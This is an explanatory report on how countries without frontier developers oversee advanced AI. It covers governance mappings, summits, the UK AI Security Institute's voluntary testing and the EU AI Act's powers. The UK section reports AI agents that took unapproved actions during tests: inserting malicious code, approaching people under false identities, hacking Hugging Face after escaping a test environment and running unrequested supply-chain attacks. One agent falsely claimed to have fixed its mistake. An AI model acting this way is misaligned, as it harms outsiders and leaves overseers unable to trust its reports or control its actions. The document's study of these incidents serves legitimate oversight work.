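# Overseeing frontier AI from outside the United States and China: institutions, participation and regional strategies

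## Why countries without frontier developers find oversight hard

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in every other country use them. Some governments outside those two countries have founded public laboratories that test new models. The European Union (EU) and South Korea have imposed legal duties on developers, while most others have published guidance, drafted bills or joined international talks. Researchers call these efforts middle-power AI governance, and they disagree about how far a state can oversee a technology that foreign companies make and run.

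The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. A frontier model is a GPAI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so it stops being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it. Lawmakers who want a firmer definition can set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

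"Middle power" has no settled meaning in international relations. In AI policy it usually means a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, rules, expertise or place in the supply chain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses as its test whether any company headquartered in the jurisdiction has trained a model that, by outside estimates, reaches California's threshold. France and Canada count as middle powers because the GPAI models released by Mistral AI and Cohere fall below that threshold.

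An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Some institutes have since changed their names, including the British one, which is now the AI Security Institute.

### A model from somewhere else

Suppose doctors at a hospital in Lima summarise patient notes with a frontier model from California. The developer trained the model abroad, chose when to release it and runs it on servers outside Peru's control. Peru's government never licensed the model and does not have its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Without them, government engineers cannot look inside the model, run it with its safeguards off or shut it down. They can only type questions and read the answers, as any customer can. If the summaries are dangerously wrong,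 the staff who could explain why work for a foreign company that has no obligation to answer Peru. Schwab and colleagues write that each state in this position must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

The government can set conditions for what public hospitals buy, and a financial supervisor can do much the same for banks. But these rules govern how a model is used, and many of its dangers depend on decisions the developer has already made. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can generate them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. If it can, people can generate them wherever the model is available.

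A national laboratory can test an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, for as long as it likes without asking permission. But anyone else can also copy the model, remove its safeguards and share it, and no order to the developer can retrieve those copies.

A government with a large market can also make compliance a condition of sale, though how much this influences developers is disputed. One argument in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is that companies can easily vary their compliance by country, giving one regulator extensive documentation and another very little while selling the same model in both markets. Others argue that a rule about the model itself takes effect everywhere, because a separate version for each market would cost too much. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, thinks trying to constrain frontier developers from outside is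 now counterproductive. He argues that the US federal government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity and that no international instrument will bind it. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how AI is deployed at home.

### The five functions of oversight

A state would need five things to oversee frontier AI.

- Access to the model, preferably before release. METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, get it through voluntary arrangements with developers, and evaluators report that they have days rather than weeks to work.
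- Skill to evaluate what the model can do. The UK's institute runs tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already achieve.
- Legal authority over the developer. The EU AI Act obliges providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, its class for the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing.
- Information about incidents. Brazil's judiciary has 72 hours to report an adverse event involving generative AI.
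- Power to act on findings. A regulator that can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model has this power, and a laboratory that can only publish its results does not.

A state can have some of what oversight requires and lack the rest. The UK's institute tests frontier models to a high technical standard, but it has no statutory mandate, companies choose which models to submit, and nothing it finds obliges them to change a model. A bank supervisor has power over the firms it regulates but cannot examine the model they rely on. Brazil's judicial reports go from one state body to another and place no duty on the company that built the model. A state can gain skill through funding and recruitment, but authority requires legislation, and even then its power to act depends on whether a company abroad has something to lose by refusing.

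### The summits

Governments have discussed these matters at a series of summits whose emphasis has moved from safety to investment and then to development. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on frontier AI. The Seoul summit in May 2024 also focused on safety. Developers made joint commitments on risk assessment, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris summit in February 2025 emphasised investment and growth. US Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth policy ahead of safety, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the closing statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused mostly on development and access. There the Swiss president offered to host the next summit in Geneva, with the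 United Arab Emirates (UAE) to follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Swiss officials also want "stable and effective processes" for talks on governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that they plan to spend nearly 6 million francs on the event and have chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead it. Every host from 2023 to 2028 is a middle power. Hosting gives a country a say over the agenda, but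 it does not provide any of the five functions.

The drift away from safety also reflects what many of these governments want. Schwab and colleagues note that much domestic AI policy in middle powers aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing power, skills and support for local languages, and that many governments find this the more pressing concern.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

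For the other half, controlling risk, the most detailed count is a working paper that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. Its five authors work at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. The paper covers twenty jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The team chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from it.

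Most AI policy trackers list a country's laws and strategies. This team recorded the individual provisions within them, noting who must do what and with what legal force. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess systemic risk, duties to evaluate or verify, prohibitions together with the monitoring of breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which an AI system causes grave harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

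The collection closed on 30 July 2026. It leaves out defence and national security, where rules are often unpublished and nobody can tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. It also leaves out companies' voluntary commitments, so it shows little of the access that evaluators have gained by agreement. AI models helped extract provisions from much of the material and translate texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, languages that nobody on the team read well enough. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. Some errors probably remain, and the paper is still a draft open to comment.

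The team found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law, meaning law whose breach has a legal consequence. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The team reports that ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions, but its list of those that do leaves only nine without any. Either way, about half the sample governs GPAI only through guidance, strategy papers and bills that have not passed. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, so governments largely agree on the topics, but few have turned them into obligations.

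The number of provisions is a poor guide to their strength. The team made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline produces more records than a short statute. Of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions, 12 are binding, and none of those 12 puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model.

The gap is clearest in evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on it across sixteen jurisdictions. Six are binding, and four of those require somebody to carry out an evaluation. The paper is inconsistent about whether one or two jurisdictions place that duty on the company that built the model. Its abstract lists only the EU, but its chapter on evaluation adds Article 30 of South Korea's framework act.

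Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow self-assessment, in which a developer tests what it built or an agency tests what it bought. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the evaluation, some as an alternative to self-assessment. Another 23 set up institutes, toolkits or standards programmes without requiring anyone to be tested. Most of the documents that name a kind of test don't define what would count as failing it. Human uplift testing, probably the most informative kind for weapons risks, appears twice in the collection.

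Eleven of the jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. The others can measure, publish and advise. Schwab and colleagues conclude that bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability, and the evidence supports them on what these bodies may legally do.

Information about incidents is even scarcer. The team found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, and half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, no binding duty in force requires AI model providers to report serious incidents. Existing duties mostly apply to banks, public bodies or online platforms, which report through channels that regulators built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. A model failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may therefore go unreported. No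 jurisdiction has a body responsible for comparing reports from different developers, so a fault common to several models could go unnoticed even if each company reported every incident.

Most of what these states have enacted governs the use of AI at home, as Leicht recommends. This is evidence of how far their authority reaches, but little evidence of whether he is right, since a government may regulate deployers because it thinks this wise or because they are the only parties it can summon.

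The method limits these findings in two ways. The team built its categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well on coverage. They also coded what texts say, which can differ from what happens in practice. Their Japanese interviewee told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", which a count of binding provisions would miss. The team also worried about the inclusion rule, because it let in documents that define only generative AI. When they reran the main analysis without the twelve documents that depended on this rule, the pattern became sharper.

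### A second assessment, from China

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, examines how ready countries are for frontier risks. Its writing group comes entirely from the conference, which is based in China, and from Chinese research institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme with Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so some of the companies subject to such governance helped assess it.

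The group rated 24 countries, including the United States and China, on public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Thirteen of the 24 are also in Schwab's sample. Military uses are again left out. For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators, and gave each indicator a tier from S (the best) to D. They published no overall scores or ranking.

On the indicator for laws and policies, the S tier requires a general AI law in force, obligations for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical principles and at least one penalty or ban against a specific product. A country can reach the A tier with only a bill before parliament and one investigation of an AI product, yet the report describes both tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". Schwab's team would have found no binding provision in a country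 that qualified for an A this way. On the indicator for regulatory bodies, by contrast, a country with a safety institute but no coordinating body or regulator gets a C.

The table shows, for each of the six areas, the share of ratings that were S or A and the indicator on which the fewest countries received either rating.

| Area | Ratings at S or A | Weakest indicator (countries at S or A, of 24) |
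|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting and sharing of near misses (6) |
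| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

High-income countries were well ahead in overall readiness. Upper-middle-income countries and the combined group of lower-middle and low-income countries had similar overall levels. Both groups lag in accountability, but upper-middle-income countries also lag in international coordination, and the poorer group in technical evaluation. These comparisons call for some caution because the poorest group consists only of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to be representative. The high-income group also includes the United States and the upper-middle-income group includes China, so neither average describes middle powers alone. The World Internet Conference adds that countries with similar overall readiness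 can have quite different strengths.

The two assessments agree most strongly that incident reporting is often lacking. Half of Schwab's jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only six of the conference's 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Both also find that countries have set up institutions and joined international talks faster than they have gained control over AI. Fourteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but only five have them for mitigating risks and controlling deployment, the indicator closest to the power to act. Because the two teams had different methods, samples and national loyalties, these shared findings are harder to dismiss as a result of how either team measured oversight.

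Schwab and colleagues describe institutes that can evaluate models but lack authority over developers, whereas the World Internet Conference finds that the ability to evaluate is itself scarce. It reports that fewer than 40 percent of countries have stable arrangements for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave) and safety audits. Both findings may be true, because Schwab's team recorded the powers that a body holds on paper and did not look at its staff, budget or equipment. An institute can lack both power over developers and the people to test their models.

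## The United Kingdom: testing frontier models by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff and money that most other institutes lack, and developers have repeatedly let it test their most capable models before release. The institute has no legal power over developers, so its access depends on their consent and, visibly since September 2026, on the US government's consent.

### A laboratory inside government

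The institute was part of the government's science department from its launch in November 2023. In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved that department and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct it.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing through the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme. The £1.5 billion is the value of the machines, so it can't be added to the budget. The US equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British sum, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

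Much of the institute's money goes further than it would in an ordinary government office because of the people it has hired. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who have worked inside these companies know where to look for problems. The companies also want to employ them, and a parliamentary committee has named access to talent and the developers' cooperation as the two things the institute depends on and must protect.

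An institute's budget affects what its tests find as well as how many it can run. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a model may achieve more when testers let it use more computing. Its briefing concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorer institute could therefore test the same model and underestimate the risk.

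### How a test happens

The institute has long-standing voluntary agreements with the major developers to receive models for testing before deployment, but each developer chooses which models to hand over and when. If a developer holds a model back, the institute can examine it after release, with whatever access the developer then offers.

Once it has a model, the institute measures what the model can do. Its research covers cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and autonomy, which includes whether a model could copy itself or evade control. The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and gives away so that other laboratories can repeat and extend the work.

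They then test the safeguards. Specialists try to get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse, and look above all for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safety rules across many kinds of request. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of this work. The institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A longer search deters casual misusers more than it would a determined, well-funded group.

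A government needs to test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, because the risk depends on the two together. A model with dangerous capabilities may be tolerable if its safeguards hold, and weak safeguards matter less if the model can do little harm.

The institute passes its findings to the developer, which can fix problems before launch. The Economist reported in February 2026 that the institute had found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and that they were gone by the time the model was released. At its best, as in this case, the voluntary system gives the developer free expert criticism in time to keep faults from reaching the public.

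The institute also briefs ministers and allied governments, and it publishes many of its results. Publication can come after the model is on sale, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in September, and outsiders then see the findings too late to argue about the release.

### What the 2026 tests found

By the end of 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10 percent two years earlier. One model had also completed a task that would normally require a human with up to ten years of experience. These were single tasks, whereas a real intrusion involves many in sequence, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The institute therefore also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

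In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May a version of the model saved later in its development completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do something, but they are a weak basis for ranking models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, and chance alone could easily produce the gap between three and six successes. The results do firmly show that two companies, within about a month of each other, had models that could finish a long attack unaided. But a simulation doesn't show how either model would fare against a network whose owners were monitoring and actively defending it.

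The April evaluation raised the institute's standing abroad. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that "many other countries are extremely interested in working with us" (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised that Britain would publish its best practice on evaluation in July.

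In July, the institute found that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, had taken actions nobody had approved during tests of their cyber skills. The agents had live internet access and took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. The models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, agents tried to insert malicious code into real software and approached real people under false identities. When testers asked one agent about its conduct, it admitted a mistake but falsely claimed to have corrected it.

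The institute's own tests had therefore reached people who had never agreed to take part. That same month, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Carelessness at one company can't explain both incidents, because the institute exists to study this danger and still ran into it. Cutting an agent off from the internet protects outsiders but also prevents testers from seeing what it would do there. Testers also can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so they have to watch the run and keep independent records, which takes staff and makes good testing even more expensive.

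The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, this time entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against targets outside the scope of its task without being asked to. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, as The Next Web reported when the institute published the results on 28 September.

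Astra completed such attacks more than four times as often, but the reason isn't clear from the figures. An attack counts only if the model both attempts it and succeeds, so the newer model may be more inclined to exceed its instructions or better at completing attacks. Customers use Astra with the filters on, so the 29.2 percent rate indicates how much the filters have to block, not the rate to expect from the released product.

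### What a developer may withhold

For the Astra test, the institute had an unreleased model from a leading company with a layer of protection removed, which almost nobody else can get. The institute says developers also give it privileged access to how they build their models. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan has called this kind of access "really, really unique" and said that Britain shares it only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

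The companies have never been required to give the institute access to their models. Leading developers promised access at Bletchley Park. But by the following year, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried by reports that the institute had failed to get some models before release.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. De Zoete told MPs that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The launch was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

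Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior official said it was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham was in New York that week, pitching the institute for a leading role in global AI safety.

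The US government wanted to go first for a security reason. A model that can break into computer systems is sensitive, and the institute belongs to a foreign, though friendly, state. But the reason hardly matters for Britain, because a third party could still shut its testers out even though they had done nothing wrong and, by every account, had good relations with the companies.

On 12 October Narayan announced that access had returned. The institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, so it is unclear how much it missed. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to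 NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If the institute gets access to a model and finds it dangerous but the developer disagrees, the institute can argue its case in private, brief ministers or publish. It can't delay the launch, and no other British body can do so based on its findings. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Narayan, in his October speech, told developers "do not release the system" if they couldn't control the risks, but this was only a request. Developers have assured MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold for what counts as unsafe and judges for itself whether a model meets it.

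### The argument over legal powers

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the fullest case yet for changing this. It calls the institute's work invaluable and lists ten gaps around it. Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, because a system can do damage before its developer sells it, and stronger safeguards for open-weight releases, which no one can reverse.

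A Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill during Parliament's next session, along with a new regulator that would be separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend a service already running. ControlAI, a campaign group, would go further and turn the institute itself into a regulator that licenses developers.

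The case for the present system rests on trust and speed. De Zoete told MPs that his staff speak to companies daily and that "trusted relationships" let them test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. A company may show a weakness to a laboratory that will help fix it, but hesitate to show it to an inspector who can fine the company or stop a launch. Testers who can settle terms informally may also start sooner than a regulator that must issue notices and allow appeals, which matters because a developer about to launch won't wait long.

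The government has argued that existing expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave this reply for the government when asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer in April and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform decisions. Oversight at the point of use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it doesn't help much with an agent that attacks outsiders while its developer is still testing it, since there is no point of use yet. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the sector-by-sector approach adaptable but concedes that frontier models may need something more centralised.

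The need to keep developers' trust is a good reason not to make the institute the regulator, and the committee accepts this by proposing two bodies. The separation would be imperfect, because the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence and developers would know it. They might then become more guarded, but this is a guess that nobody has yet tested in Britain. Trust has given the institute valuable access to Astra and Mythos Preview, but it did not secure access to Mythos 5.1.

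A statute might not have done so either. If the White House tells an American company to keep a model in the United States and British law requires the company to hand it over, the company is likely to obey the government that can do it more harm. Britain could bar the model from its market, but the company might accept that for a while, and British users would go without it. The committee describes most leading developers as beyond the country's "jurisdictional reach".

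The case for legal powers is stronger once a test has produced a bad finding. A regulator that already had the institute's evidence could stop a company from offering the model in Britain, even if Washington objected, which would give developers a reason to listen to the institute earlier. The institute would still bargain for access much as it does now, but its findings would have consequences, which they currently lack.

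Parliament also has a grievance about the informal arrangement. In July, MPs asked to meet the institute as evidence for their inquiry. The institute took nearly two months to respond, and then offered a date on which they couldn't attend. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work." A slow reply proves little by itself, but a body that depends on companies' goodwill has a strong reason to put those relationships first. Parliament would be wise to set out in law what the institute owes to the public.

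### From promised bill to cyber bill

In January 2025 British ministers agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). No such bill was before Parliament by August 2026, when Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it proved the right way to keep the public safe.

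On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but he chose to use a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the security duties that operators of critical services have had since 2018 and brings more of their IT suppliers under the rules. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would explore changes to the bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

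Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might fall on the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack. They can report that a system failed, but the developer holds the records that could explain why its agent attacked them.

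A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government's changes would also limit international sharing of information under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would exclude Japan, India, Brazil and every African country.

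Commentators disagree about how much power the new clause gives the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, an executive at the technology company HelmGuard, thinks it addresses very little of the problem. In an opinion piece, *Cyber security*, he says the government could gather information once a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent had caused an incident, but companies wouldn't have to report near misses. When MPs debated the bill in late November, the minister couldn't immediately give an example of what the clause would cover.

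The two readings are compatible if the power is wide but applies only after something has gone wrong. Such a power would bring a real gain in information about incidents and perhaps give Britain its first legal authority over a foreign developer. It would not change access before release, and its effect would depend heavily on the secondary legislation. The weakest part seems to be that near misses would be covered only voluntarily. Miller's company found one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems and blocked it in time. Because nothing was lost, there was no incident to investigate. Another company with the same agent and poorer defences would have had no warning.

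On 30 November Burnham went further than his ministers had. He told MPs that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Its directors had written to him the day before (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham proposed requiring developers to be transparent about risks and report incidents, and having independent experts assess how well they manage those risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

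These are close to the duties the Commons committee wants in British law. Burnham intends to seek them through an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The committee also supports international talks, but it warned ministers not to let them delay safeguards at home.

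## The European Union: legal powers over models built elsewhere

Unlike Britain, the EU can order a developer to change a frontier model, but it is still building the testing capacity that Britain already has. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer in California or China, examine its model, take the model off the European market and fine the company. It exercises these powers through its AI Office, the only evaluation body Schwab and colleagues found that has the power to act on its results.

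### How the law reaches a foreign company

The AI Act applies to any company that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. A company does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even free of charge. It might sell access online, publish the weights for download or put the model inside its own app. A developer based elsewhere must usually appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and deals with the AI Office.

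The law therefore applies to the sale of a model, not its training. Its force comes from the size of the EU market, about 450 million people, which a developer would find much harder to give up than Peru's.

Developers of all GPAI models have had some basic duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office must therefore check when a company released each model as well as who made it, according to experts cited in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December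 2027 and later, but it did not change the timetable for GPAI models.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Heavier duties fall on developers of GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Engineers estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

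The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Meta published the figures for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its compute was 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. California's law would still not count the larger model as a frontier model.

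A model's total parameter count can overstate the compute used to train it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count towards its training compute. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that compute comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, although the model was among the strongest open-weight models of its day. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

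The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run. Developers now use a good deal of computing in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Commission counts that computing too, but leading developers no longer publish the figures outsiders would need to check their totals, so the AI Office has to rely largely on what they report.

### What the developers owe

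Article 55 of the Act sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control.

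The article doesn't set a number of tests or a deadline for reports. Independent experts filled in such details in the GPAI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company an agreed way to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

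Under that chapter, a developer describes in advance how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report around the time of release. As in Britain, the company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, but here it has to write it down and a regulator can challenge it. The chapter also generally calls for outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes their use as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 itself requires only that the developer evaluate the model, so a company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that it doesn't need them.

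The Code sets these deadlines for a first report. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

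The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates the attack to 11 to 13 July 2026 and says that on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. A company with poor monitoring would have more time to report, because it would take longer to learn what its agents had done.

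### From a request to a fine

The AI Office starts by requesting information under Article 91, which lets the Commission require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

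If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through the interface customers use, or for deeper technical access, including to the source code. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act doesn't require a licence, so a developer can launch without waiting for an evaluation or approval.

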